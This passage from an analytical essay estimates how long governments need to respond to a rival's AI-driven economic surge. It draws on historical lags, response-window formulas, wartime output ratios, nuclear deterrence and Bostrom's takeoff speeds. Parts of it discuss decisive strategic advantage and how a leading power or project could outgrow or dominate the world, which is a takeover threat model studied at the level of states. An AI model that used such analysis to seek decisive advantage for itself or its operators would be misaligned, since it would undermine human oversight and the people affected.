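The equipment controls also depended on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. Japan's restrictions took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch ones on 1 September, more than nine months after the American rules. China's share of machine sales at the Dutch company ASML rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because ASML was filling older orders.

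The decision had taken even longer than the repair. In March 2021, a commission that Congress had set up to study AI recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Commerce Department acted 19 months later. That is an upper estimate of the decision lag, because not everyone in government accepted the recommendation at once.

Even an export control without gaps takes effect only when the target runs out of what it has stored. Suppose the surging country has a stockpile equal to m months of use at the current rate, cannot make the product itself, and doubles its use every T months. The stockpile then lasts

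t = T × log₂(1 + 0.693 × m/T)

A stockpile of 12 months' current use lasts about nine months if use doubles every year, seven and a half if it doubles every six months, and just under six if it doubles every three. Faster growth therefore makes a cut in supplies take effect sooner. But the country's output still grows by a factor of 2.4 before the stockpile runs out if use doubles every six months, and by 3.8 if it doubles every three. The country would also have a strong incentive to develop a substitute during that time.

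### Building as a response

Expanding one's own industry is the safest response to a rival's industrial growth. It threatens nobody directly, and it is the only response in this section that can compound. But construction takes time, and ordinary governments rarely order it at emergency speed.

American rearmament before and during the Second World War is the usual example of rapid conversion. On 16 May 1940, as German forces broke through in France, Roosevelt called for a capacity of 50,000 aircraft a year. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943. Output doubled about every nine months over those three years and passed Roosevelt's figure in 1943. British and French orders had begun to expand the industry before 1940, so this growth built on an expansion already under way.

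The government left much of civilian industry alone until the country was at war. American companies built more than three and a half million cars in 1941 and didn't stop making civilian ones until February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941, finished the first bomber there in autumn 1942, and was building roughly one an hour in 1944. Total munitions output peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after Roosevelt's speech.

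This record shows that an ordinary economy with unemployed workers and political will can increase production of one priority product explosively. If a surging country doubled its output every year, a rival that repeated the aircraft programme could narrow the gap in one product for a few years. The rival would then run short of workers, while an automated economy would not.

New weapons designs take much longer than new factories. GAO's June 2025 review of major American weapons programmes put the average time from start to first usable capability at almost 12 years. Governments can move faster with existing designs. American marines in Iraq asked for more than a thousand mine-resistant trucks in February 2005, but the Pentagon didn't make the trucks its top purchasing priority until May 2007. Manufacturers were delivering more than a thousand a month by the end of that year, so the decision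 took about four times as long as the increase in production.

A rival could also try to build its own AI economy. Data centres can be built faster than chip factories. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in an empty factory in Memphis in 122 days. The first buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were operating about 15 months after construction began, though many large data centres take two years or more. A country that cannot obtain the chips would also need factories to make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first large factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

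Supplying a data centre with electricity can take longer than building it. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power project completed in 2023 began operating almost five years after its developer requested a grid connection. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about a decade each to build, while Chinese companies often need five or six years to build a reactor. xAI avoided some of the wait by bringing in mobile gas turbines, but turbines are also in short supply. Solar farms and batteries are faster to build once a developer has permission to connect them, and China added about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024.

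A rival that built all the parts at the same time would wait only for the slowest one, usually power or chips. Two to five years is a reasonable range for a large national programme that starts with little spare capacity. The rival would then have the beginnings of an automated economy. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four more years to double once machines can do all the work, so the follower would go through the same slow start as the leader.

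### What a week's delay cost in 2020

Almost all governments faced exponential growth in coronavirus infections in early 2020, though none has faced an explosively growing foreign economy. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, and Britain announced its lockdown on 23 March, seven and a half weeks after the WHO's declaration. That is fast by ordinary standards for closing most of a national economy, but if infections double every five days, they rise more than a thousandfold in that time.

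In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated how many cases and deaths earlier action would have prevented. They fitted a model of the epidemic in American counties to reported cases, deaths and travel between counties, then reran it with the same control measures starting earlier. In the preprint version, starting one week earlier would have prevented about 62% of the cases reported by 3 May and 55% of the deaths. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 84% of the cases and 83% of the deaths.

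The results follow the same arithmetic as economic growth during a delay. If starting one week earlier would have prevented 62% of cases, the actual total was 1/0.38, or 2.6, times what it would have been. For two weeks the factor is 1/0.16, or 6.3, close to 2.6 squared. Each week of delay therefore multiplied cases by about two and a half, a doubling time of just over five days.

Britain's public inquiry reached a similar result. Its November 2025 report cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told members of parliament in July 2020 that when advisers saw in mid-March that cases were doubling every three days, they urged the government to introduce the remaining measures as soon as possible. The lockdown came about a week after that advice.

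These estimates assume that people would have accepted the same restrictions a week earlier, when fewer deaths had been reported. Many people had also begun staying home before governments told them to, so it is hard to separate the effect of the official decision from the effect of fear.

Governments would have much more calendar time to respond to a surging economy than they had with the virus. Infections doubled about as many times in one week of March 2020 as an economy that doubles every six months would in eight months. If a rival could decide on a response in seven and a half weeks, as Britain did with the virus, the surging economy would grow by only about 22% in that time. The pandemic is evidence that governments can make drastic decisions within weeks, even though that was too slow for the virus.

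A rival may not match that speed. Deaths at home made the danger of the virus plain, whereas rapid growth abroad brings cheap imports and profits along with the threat. Governments also had authority over the people whose behaviour they needed to change, but a rival has none over foreign factories, whose owners would resist.

A late response can also reverse an epidemic more easily than an economic surge. When a lockdown pushes transmission low enough, infections fall because sick people recover or die. Britain's daily deaths peaked about two weeks after its lockdown began and then declined. Factories and robots last for years, so a response that stopped a surge would still leave the surging country with everything it had built. Epidemics also slow down by themselves as they run out of people to infect. An economy may eventually reach limits too, but a rival could not count on that happening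 within a few months.

### International agreements

Agreement with the surging country would be safer than coercion, but negotiations also take time. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that AI was reshaping economies and security faster than institutions could adapt.

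A year would be quick for the UN's work on AI governance. A UN timeline dates the mandate for that work to 2024, and the first Global Dialogue on the subject met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to GDN Online, the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. If governments met Guterres's deadline, they would have a framework about three years after the mandate, and would then have to put it into practice.

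The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is one of the fastest major environmental treaties. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985. Governments signed the protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. They had already agreed on a general convention on the ozone layer two months before the discovery was published, and producers could develop substitutes. Under a limit on industrial growth, the country with the surging economy would have to give up a far larger advantage, and inspectors would have to verify far more activity.

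### The price of speed

The cases show a rough trade-off between speed and provocation. Quick responses use forces and legal powers that a government already has, and most deprive the other side of something, which gives it a reason to retaliate. Building factories or negotiating a treaty provokes less but takes years. The order against Fable 5 was an exception because it applied to a domestic company. A fast, peaceful response to a foreign surge is harder to find. Governments can call for talks within hours, but talks don't affect output until they produce an agreement.

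Coercive responses also take longer than the time needed to carry them out, because leaders hesitate before taking large risks. The decision to launch the Syrian strike took five months, though the strike itself took one night. Kennedy decided in six days, but he chose a less violent option than his generals wanted, the missiles were close to readiness, and Congress had already given him authority to act. Without a similar deadline, a rival considering force against a nuclear-armed economic power would probably deliberate for months.

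A slow surge would let a rival choose safe responses, while a fast one would push it towards dangerous responses or force it to start responding before the evidence was clear. The table gives the lags in each case. The implementation lag ends at the first substantial effect unless otherwise noted. Several decision lags are approximate because governments rarely record when they first believed an assessment.

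| Type of response | Case | Decision lag | Implementation lag | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a domestic company | Fable 5, 2026 | At most 3 days after release | Same day | Cut off all customers; lifted after 18 days |
| Naval quarantine | Cuba, 1962 | 6 days | Under 2 days; 6 days to Soviet agreement | Risk of nuclear war |
| Strike on a single site | Syria, 2007 | About 5 months | One night | Risk of retaliation and wider war |
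| Emergency production programme | Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 2 to 3½ months | 7 months to first doses; longer for mass supply | High cost and supply shortages |
| Urgent purchase of an existing design | Mine-resistant trucks, 2005–07 | 27 months | 7 months to mass production | Works only if a suitable design exists |
| Export controls | AI chips, 2022–23 | Up to 19 months | Days to take legal effect; 1 year to close the first gap | Substitutes, stockpiles and dependence on allies |
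| National AI build-out | Recent data centres, chip factories and power plants | Varies | 4 months to 2 years for data centres; about 2 to 5 years for a full programme | Rival starts far behind |
| Industrial conversion | United States, 1940–43 | Up to 21 months for full conversion | 3½ years from first call to peak output | Diverts workers and civilian production |
| International agreement | Montreal Protocol, 1985–89 | 28 months | 15 months to enter into force | Needs the surging country's consent |
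| New major weapon | American programmes, GAO's 2025 review | Not included in GAO's figure | Almost 12 years | May be obsolete on arrival |

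## The growth rate at which the response window closes

Whether a delay of 18 months is too long depends on how much the surging country's output has to grow before a response stops working. Suppose a rival could detect the first sign of a surge when the two countries produced equal amounts, and its response would fail once the surging country produced four times as much. The surging country's output has to double twice in between, which takes 24 months if it doubles every year. A response with an 18-month delay then arrives with six months to spare. If output doubles every six months, the two doublings take only 12 months, and the response arrives six months late, when the surging country already produces eight times as much as its rival.

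### The window for steady growth

Let a be the output ratio at the first detectable sign and R the ratio at the decisive threshold. The number of doublings between them is

n = log₂(R/a)

With a steady doubling time T, these doublings take n·T months. Subtracting the total delay L leaves the response window:

window = n·T − L

The response window closes when the doubling time T falls to L/n, and any faster growth also leaves no usable time. The table gives this doubling time, with the annual growth rate in brackets.

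| Total delay | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months (300%) | 3 months (1,500%) | 2 months (6,300%) |
| 12 months | 12 months (100%) | 6 months (300%) | 4 months (700%) |
| 18 months | 18 months (59%) | 9 months (152%) | 6 months (300%) |
| 24 months | 24 months (41%) | 12 months (100%) | 8 months (183%) |

Detecting a surge earlier can make up for a slow government. A rival with an 18-month delay and a window of two doublings runs out of time once the doubling time falls to nine months. Detecting the surge one doubling sooner would lower that threshold to six months, as would cutting the delay to 12 months.

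In the formula, a response works fully until the threshold and not at all afterwards. Most real responses would lose their effect gradually, so it matters little whether a window close to zero is positive or negative.

### The window for each type of response

The cases in the previous section give rough values for L. Each value of L in the table is the time governments took to decide and act, plus six months for assessment, which is within the one to fifteen months estimated earlier. For the national AI build-out, the table assumes three months to decide. The last three columns give the doubling time, in months, at which the window closes.

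| Response, at the speed of past cases | Total delay in months | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval quarantine | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Strike on a single site | 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emergency production, first output | 16 | 16 | 8 | 5.3 |
| National AI build-out | 33 to 69 | 33 to 69 | 17 to 35 | 11 to 23 |
| Export controls, first gap closed | 37 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
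| Industrial conversion, peak output | 48 | 48 | 24 | 16 |
| International agreement in force | 49 | 49 | 25 | 16 |

The growth rate at which the window closes depends on the response. With two doublings available, the window closes at a doubling time of about three months for a quarantine and almost three years for a slow build-out. At a doubling time of one year, only the first three responses would arrive in time. At six months, a strike would arrive with one month to spare, and an emergency production programme would be four months late.

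The assessment time matters most for the fast responses. The window for a strike would close at a doubling time of three months if a rival needed only one month to reach a believed assessment, and at ten months if it needed fifteen. A single visible event could shorten the assessment much further. Two weeks of assessment followed by a decision and a quarantine at Kennedy's speed would take about three weeks. With two doublings allowed for the response, the window would stay open until output doubled every 11 days.

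Some of these delays are too optimistic. If the surging country held a year's supply of the blocked goods at its current rate of use, the window for a quarantine would close at a doubling time of about seven months instead of three.

The number of doublings also varies with the response. Suppose a rival can destroy 40 plants and the surging country has 20 when the first sign appears. One doubling brings the country to the rival's limit, so the column for one doubling applies and the window for a strike closes at 11 months. A quarantine might keep working through several doublings if the surging country depended on imports it could not replace.

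### Faster growth shows at a smaller size

The tables so far hold n constant across growth rates. But the masking calculation showed that a fast-growing sector becomes visible in GDP while it is still small, so faster growth leaves more doublings between the sign and the threshold.

Take as the sign an AI-driven sector that adds one percentage point to a quarter's growth, and as the threshold a sector as large as the rest of the economy. Binder uses the same milestone in the simpler of the two models in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, where total output has doubled once the autonomous sector matches the existing economy. If the rest of the economy stands still, the sector reaches the sign at a size of

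s = 0.01/(2^(3/T) − 1.01)

relative to the rest, and log₂(1/s) doublings remain.

| Doubling time | Size at the sign | Doublings to the threshold | Months to the threshold | Window with an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.6% | 4.2 | 50 | 32 months |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 5.3 | 32 | 14 months |
| 3 months | 1.0% | 6.6 | 20 | 2 months |
| 1 month | 0.14% | 9.4 | 9 | 9 months late |

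With an 18-month delay, the response window now closes at a doubling time of about 2.6 months, compared with nine months under the fixed-n formula with two doublings.

The two results differ because they place the sign at different points. Two doublings before the threshold, the AI-driven sector is already a quarter as large as the rest of the economy. If the sector doubles every three months, accurate GDP figures would show it at 1%, almost five doublings earlier. Total output grows by slightly less than one doubling between that sign and the threshold, but this takes 20 months instead of three because nearly all of the economy isn't growing at first.

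The longer window therefore depends on the rival recognising the sector's significance while it is still small. If the surging country hid its figures, or the rival's analysts refused to believe them until the sector reached a quarter of the economy, the fixed-n result of nine months would apply.

The calculation is also slightly optimistic because it measures the sector, and starts the 18 months, at the beginning of the quarter that shows the extra point, about four months before the figure is released. If the 18 months started at the release, the total delay would be 22 months and the window would close at a doubling time of about three and a half months.

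This change of method helps the slower responses most. The window for industrial conversion, which has a 48-month delay, closes at a doubling time of 11 months, compared with 24 under the fixed-n formula with two doublings. The window for an international agreement closes at just under 12 months. Rivals that read the figures correctly could therefore still use the safest responses against an economy that doubled every year, but with almost no time to spare.

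### A rival that grows too

A rival with an AI industry of its own would probably not stand still. If its output doubles every T_rival months, the ratio between the two economies after t months has grown by a factor of

2^(t/T) ÷ 2^(t/T_rival) = 2^(t·(1/T − 1/T_rival))

The ratio therefore has its own doubling time:

T_ratio = 1/(1/T − 1/T_rival)

The table gives it in months for different combinations. The first column for the rival roughly matches China's present growth.

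| Surging country doubles in | Rival doubles in 16 years | Rival doubles in 24 months | Rival doubles in 12 months | Rival doubles in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.8 | 24 | Ratio constant | Rival gains |
| 6 months | 6.2 | 8 | 12 | Ratio constant |
| 3 months | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4 | 6 |

Ordinary growth in the rival's economy makes almost no difference, but even moderately explosive growth helps the rival a great deal. With an 18-month delay and two doublings, the ratio between the two economies has to double in less than nine months to close the window. If the rival's economy doubles every 12 months, the surging country's has to double in about five.

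Trade could give a rival such growth without a deliberate response. Forethought imagines an American AI advising German workers on how to build robots in their existing factories. Because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, Forethought tentatively expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place elsewhere, even if American companies own the best AI. The US government could block such sales, but this would take a large effort and go against the interests of American companies. A surging country would therefore find it hard to pull far ahead if it sold its technology freely. Keeping its AI at home might slow its growth at first but could still increase its lead.

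A rival that copied the surging country's methods would eventually match its growth rate, and the ratio of their outputs would then stop rising but not fall. To hold a threefold advantage, the surging country needs a lead of about 19 months if output doubles every year, 9.5 months if it doubles every six months, and less than five months if it doubles every three. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, says that the leading project in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Most leads in that range would produce a threefold advantage if output doubled every three months, but only the longer ones would if it doubled every year.

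### What ratio has decided wars

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. The decisive threshold used here is lower, because it is only the point at which a given response fails. The best evidence about either level of advantage comes from past wars, and it does not support a particular ratio.

The Second World War is the clearest case of victory by production. In *The economics of World War II*, Harrison (1998) compares the great powers on each side, using the alliances as they stood in 1942. Before the war, the Allies' combined GDP was 2.4 times that of the Axis. The ratio fell to 2 in 1941, partly because Germany had gained the resources of France, and rose to 3.3 in 1944. These figures are approximate, and Harrison warns on the book's data page, *Economics of WW2*, that a spreadsheet error affected the Soviet figures in the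 published table.

The Allies suffered a series of defeats despite a twofold advantage. Harrison quotes the historian Richard Overy, who writes that "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual outcome". Harrison argues that surprise, speed and skill mattered more than resources until about the end of 1941, and that resources decided the war only after the Axis had failed to win quickly. Going from equal output to a ratio of 3.3 takes 1.7 doublings. If 3.3 were the threshold, an 18-month delay would close the window at a doubling time of about 10 months. Even this ratio did not settle the war at once, since the Allies had to fight into 1945.

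Countries with equal GDP could also produce different amounts of weapons. Germany and the Soviet Union had economies of about the same size in 1938, and the German invasion then gave Germany a substantial advantage. The Soviet Union survived partly because it turned an unusually large share of its output into arms. In 1942–44, the Allies together made at least two and a half times as much as the Axis in every broad category of ground and air weapons, and five times as many tanks.

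The larger side can even be the weaker one. In a passage reproduced in *Power of Nations* (2021), the political scientist Michael Beckley points out that China lost the Opium Wars even though it had more than twice Britain's GDP and an army of 800,000 against a British force of 7,000. Beckley argues that a poor country with a huge population uses up most of its output on feeding, policing and defending itself, and he proposes GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough measure of what remains. According to transnational.live's *The power of nations* (2019), the side with more of these net resources won 70% of disputes and nearly 80% of wars over the past two centuries.

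Beckley's measure would magnify an AI-driven surge, because a country that doubles its output while its population stays the same quadruples its score. The reasoning behind the measure still applies, since machines that build machines do not need the food, housing and pensions that absorb most of a country's output today. But Beckley measured only how often the side with more resources wins, and the weaker side won about one war in five.

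Another reason to expect a high threshold is that countries fight with the weapons they have already built. Suppose two countries each own weapons equal to ten years of production, and each year's output only replaces what they retire. One country's weapons output then starts to double every six months. After six months it makes weapons twice as fast as its rival, but its arsenal takes about 25 months to become twice as large as its rival's. With a three-month doubling time, this takes 15 months. If the rival could detect the surge at its start and needed 18 months to respond, the window would close at a doubling time of just under four months. If the criterion were twice the output rather than twice the arsenal, the window would close at a doubling time of 18 months.

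The ten-year figure is only an illustration, and new weapons could make old ones nearly worthless. A large stock of tanks would not help much against a million cheap drones if the drones could destroy them.

The starting ratio also affects n. Forethought sets the threshold for outgrowing the world at half of world output, because a country or trading bloc above that level could stop trading with the rest and still pull ahead, provided that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so to reach half while other economies stayed the same size, it would need to triple its economy, which takes 1.6 doublings. To produce three times as much as the rest of the world, it would need 3.2 doublings.

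A single company would need a far larger rise in productivity to outcompete the world. In a reply included in KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise, or about 13 doublings. Christiano considers such a jump unlikely and expects large coalitions to overtake small groups.

Alliances can change the ratio of two sides' economic output much faster than growth can. When the Second World War began, the Allies were mainly Britain and France, which, not counting their empires, together produced about 70% as much as Germany, Italy and Japan. The Soviet Union and the United States joined the Allies in 1941. A rival that won over two large economies might at least double its side's output in a few months.

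### Nuclear weapons and output ratios

All these wars were between countries without nuclear weapons, apart from the last days of the war against Japan. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked does not need to match its enemy's output. Britain bases its deterrent on four submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, a gap of about ten doublings, yet the United States has not tried to disarm North Korea by force since its first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea's alliance with China and its artillery within range of Seoul also help explain this restraint.

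If crossing the decisive threshold means being able to conquer a rival, nuclear weapons might raise the threshold so far that no output ratio reaches it. The response window would then never close, however fast the surging country grew.

Enough production could still undermine deterrence. Suppose a surging country has to spend ten dollars on missile defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on missiles, and both devote the same share of output to the contest. The surging country would then need ten times its rival's output. Starting from equal output, that would take 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at a six-month doubling time. If defence cost a hundred times as much as attack, it would take 6.6 doublings, or 40 months. These cost ratios are hypothetical, and nobody knows whether any amount of production could make a defence reliable enough, since letting through even a few warheads could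 mean losing several cities. Sensors that could find submarines might matter more than output, and a country could develop them without first outproducing its rivals.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the closest historical test of a decisive military lead. It lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post disagree about whether the United States could have used the monopoly to dominate the world. One argues that attacking Soviet cities in the first year, while quickly building more bombs, might have been enough. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941–42 and could have survived losing a few cities. A third suggests that a government would probably not gamble on an even chance of global supremacy or destruction. A seemingly decisive advantage may therefore have little effect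 if leaders are unwilling to use it.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent a country from being outgrown peacefully. A threat of nuclear war over a trading partner's growth would be hard to make credible. Forethought considers a country that becomes dominant without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. A nuclear-armed rival could keep its territory and still lose its allies, its markets and its influence over what happens in space. If a rival wants to prevent those losses, the relevant threshold is economic, and the earlier tables apply.

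A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would be in a more dangerous position. It might have a strong reason to act before the surging country finished its defences, so a closing window could itself cause a crisis.

### Bostrom's three takeoffs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by how long it takes to go from human-level AI to a machine far more capable than people. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom argues that people would have time to adapt during a slow takeoff but would have to rely on existing preparations in a fast one, because "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

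Almost every response in the table above would fit within a slow takeoff, and none would fit within a fast one. A moderate takeoff could last six months or six years, so knowing that a takeoff is moderate is not enough to determine whether a rival has time to respond. The window formula is useful mainly for moderate takeoffs, where the total delay and the time to the threshold are similar in length.

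The classes also measure something different from output. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's equation for the speed of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power/recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplies nearly all the effort, its contribution rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, then its intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. Bostrom expects optimization power to increase and thinks recalcitrance will probably fall, so he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

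The guide criticises the argument for speed. It suggests that developers would probably have used up spare hardware and the knowledge on the internet before reaching human-level AI. The argument then rests on a huge increase in effort, but Bostrom does not estimate how large the increase would be or would need to be. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects more bluntly that scientific and engineering projects do not happen in hours or days.

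That objection is strongest for physical production, where construction alone takes months. But a single country could still go through a fast takeoff in software and a moderate one in industry. A rival might then have years to respond to growing drone and steel production, but no usable time to respond to cyberattacks or new weapons designs. For cyberattacks and weapons designs, the industrial doubling time would be the wrong number to put into the formula.

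### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar timing problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. Its 2001 safeguards glossary bases the deadline for detecting a diversion on how quickly a country could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

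| Material | Time to convert it | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of the same materials | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same conversion times. The deadlines determine how often inspectors visit, and the agency can set longer ones for a country once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

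A similar rule for economic growth would set the deadline by the doubling time. If a rival needs three months to decide and nine to act, the longest it can take to reach a believed assessment after the first sign is

n·T − 12 months

With two doublings, this allows 12 months if output doubles every year, six months if it doubles every nine months, and no time if it doubles every six months. At that speed, even perfect intelligence would not help the rival unless it also decided or acted faster.

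The nuclear detection deadlines leave no time for a response. For metal, the deadline is longer than the conversion time, so a country could finish the weapon parts before a monthly inspection found anything missing. The IAEA deliberately keeps the conversion times short by assuming that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

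The agency has inspectors inside the buildings and a physical basis for its threshold, both of which an economic monitor would lack. It sets the threshold at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. No comparable quantity marks the point at which an economy becomes too large to oppose.

The deadlines in the table apply to abrupt diversions, in which a bomb's worth of material disappears in a short time. For a gradual diversion, inspectors compare measured stocks with the records over a longer accounting period. An industrial surge is closer to the gradual case, in which measurement errors can hide each small change.

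### How far a slow start restores the window

The window formula assumes a constant doubling time for output, but in Binder's model of the transition the first doubling takes much longer than the later ones. The table subtracts each of three total delays from the time the model takes to double and to quadruple utility output, Binder's proxy for the size of the economy. It assumes the rival detects the change as soon as full automation begins. The fast case has round-the-clock production and no construction delay, while the slower case adds a half-year construction delay and reinvests half of output.

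| Total delay | Fast case, until 2 times | Fast case, until 4 times | Slower case, until 2 times | Slower case, until 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months (strike) | 18 months | 35 months | 41 months | 68 months |
| 18 months | 11 months | 28 months | 34 months | 61 months |
| 48 months (industrial conversion) | 19 months late | 2 months late | 4 months | 31 months |

If output doubled steadily every year, an 18-month response would arrive six months after the first doubling. With the slow start, the response window is instead 11 to 34 months. In the slower case, even full industrial conversion would be possible.

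The rival could probably detect the change before it appeared in electricity figures, because machinery and metals grow first in the model and the number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. But the surging country could use the same machinery and metals to make weapons. If the decisive threshold is drone or missile output rather than the size of the whole economy, the country could cross it long before utility output doubled. Weapons production would take machines away from making more machines, so arming early would slow the country's industrial growth.

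The slow start helps a rival only if it begins responding during that period. Suppose a rival recognises the surge only after output has doubled, and then needs 18 months to respond. In the slower case, the second doubling takes about 28 months, so the rival would respond about ten months before it was complete. In the fast case, the second doubling takes about 17 months, so the response would come about a month too late.

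## What changes if growth keeps accelerating

The previous section mostly used a constant doubling time to estimate the response window. If production also improves technology, each doubling takes less time than the last. The surging country then reaches any threshold sooner, and figures of a given age understate its current output by more. A lead of a few months also produces a growing gap in output, unless the rival can quickly copy the leader's methods.

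### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The time for all the doublings together, however many there are, is

T + q·T + q²·T + … = T/(1 − q)

If the next doubling takes a year and q is one half, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and all of them fit within 24 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) retells a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the research that makes computers faster. Every doubling of computer speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the series ends after four years.

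Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots, that growth would take one to five doublings to become twice as fast, implies a gentler acceleration in most cases. If the growth rate doubles every m doublings, then q = 2^(−1/m). With m = 3, q is about 0.79, and all the doublings that start with a one-year doubling fit within about 58 months. With m = 5 they take 93 months. Output after t months is

output = starting output/(1 − t/t*)^m

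where t* is the total time T/(1 − q). Economists call this hyperbolic growth. At t* the formula gives infinite output, so it has to fail at some earlier date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth had in fact begun to slow within about a decade of their paper. A hyperbola can fit a long record well and still say little about when the acceleration will stop.

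### What an observer misses

The table shows current output as a multiple of the latest figure, assuming that figure dates from the start of a one-year doubling.

| Age of the figure | Steady growth | Growth rate doubles every 3 doublings | Growth rate doubles every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 24 months | 4 | 4.9 | No limit |
| 36 months | 8 | 18 | No limit |
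| 48 months | 16 | 187 | No limit |

With an 18-month delay, output is 4 times the observed level under the fastest acceleration, compared with 2.8 times under steady growth. The rival's estimate would probably be further off than this comparison suggests, because it has data only on past doublings. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the doubling before the one-year doubling took two years. A rival that assumed the next doubling would also take two years would multiply its old figure by 1.7, when the right factor was 4.

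Acceleration also shortens the response window. With n doublings between the first sign and the decisive threshold, the window becomes

window = T·(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) − L

where T is now the length of the first of those doublings. For a total delay of 18 months, the table gives the value of T, in months, at which the window closes.

| Doublings to the threshold | Steady growth | Growth rate doubles every 3 doublings | Growth rate doubles every doubling |
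|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Acceleration makes a modest difference if the threshold is only two doublings away, but a much larger one if the threshold is distant. Under steady growth, a rival that can hold out for ten doublings has five times as long as one that can hold out for two. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first rival has only a third longer, because the later doublings take almost no time. Allies and large arsenals would therefore give a rival much less extra time than under steady growth.

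### Chance, and recognising acceleration

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model improvements in AI software as arriving at random moments, with each improvement making the next likely to come sooner. In their example, where each improvement doubles capability, the expected time left is 4.2 times the current doubling time. There is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.1 times and a 5% chance that it is more than 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to respond and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while doubling still takes about 5.6 months. If it planned for the average case, it would wait until doubling took 2.8 months.

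These numbers depend on the assumption that the government knows how strongly growth accelerates. When Li and colleagues use a range of plausible values instead, growth accelerates without limit in about three-quarters of cases. In those cases, the median time left is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of having more than five years. They present the numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

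The model also shows how long it takes to tell accelerating growth from steady growth. It assumes an ideal observer who sees every improvement and knows both the initial pace and how strong any acceleration would be. If progress comes in doublings, the results imply that the observer needs eight or nine of them to be right 95% of the time, and by then only about a tenth of the expected time is left. If progress comes in steps of 1%, the observer needs about 130 steps, by which point capability has grown less than fourfold and about 60% of the expected time is left.

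National output grows through many small additions, so it is closer to the case of 1% steps. But a rival would see quarterly totals instead of each new factory, and would have to estimate the initial growth rate from those same totals. It could easily recognise explosive growth from one or two data releases and still need several more to learn that the growth was accelerating.

### Why output would not reach infinity

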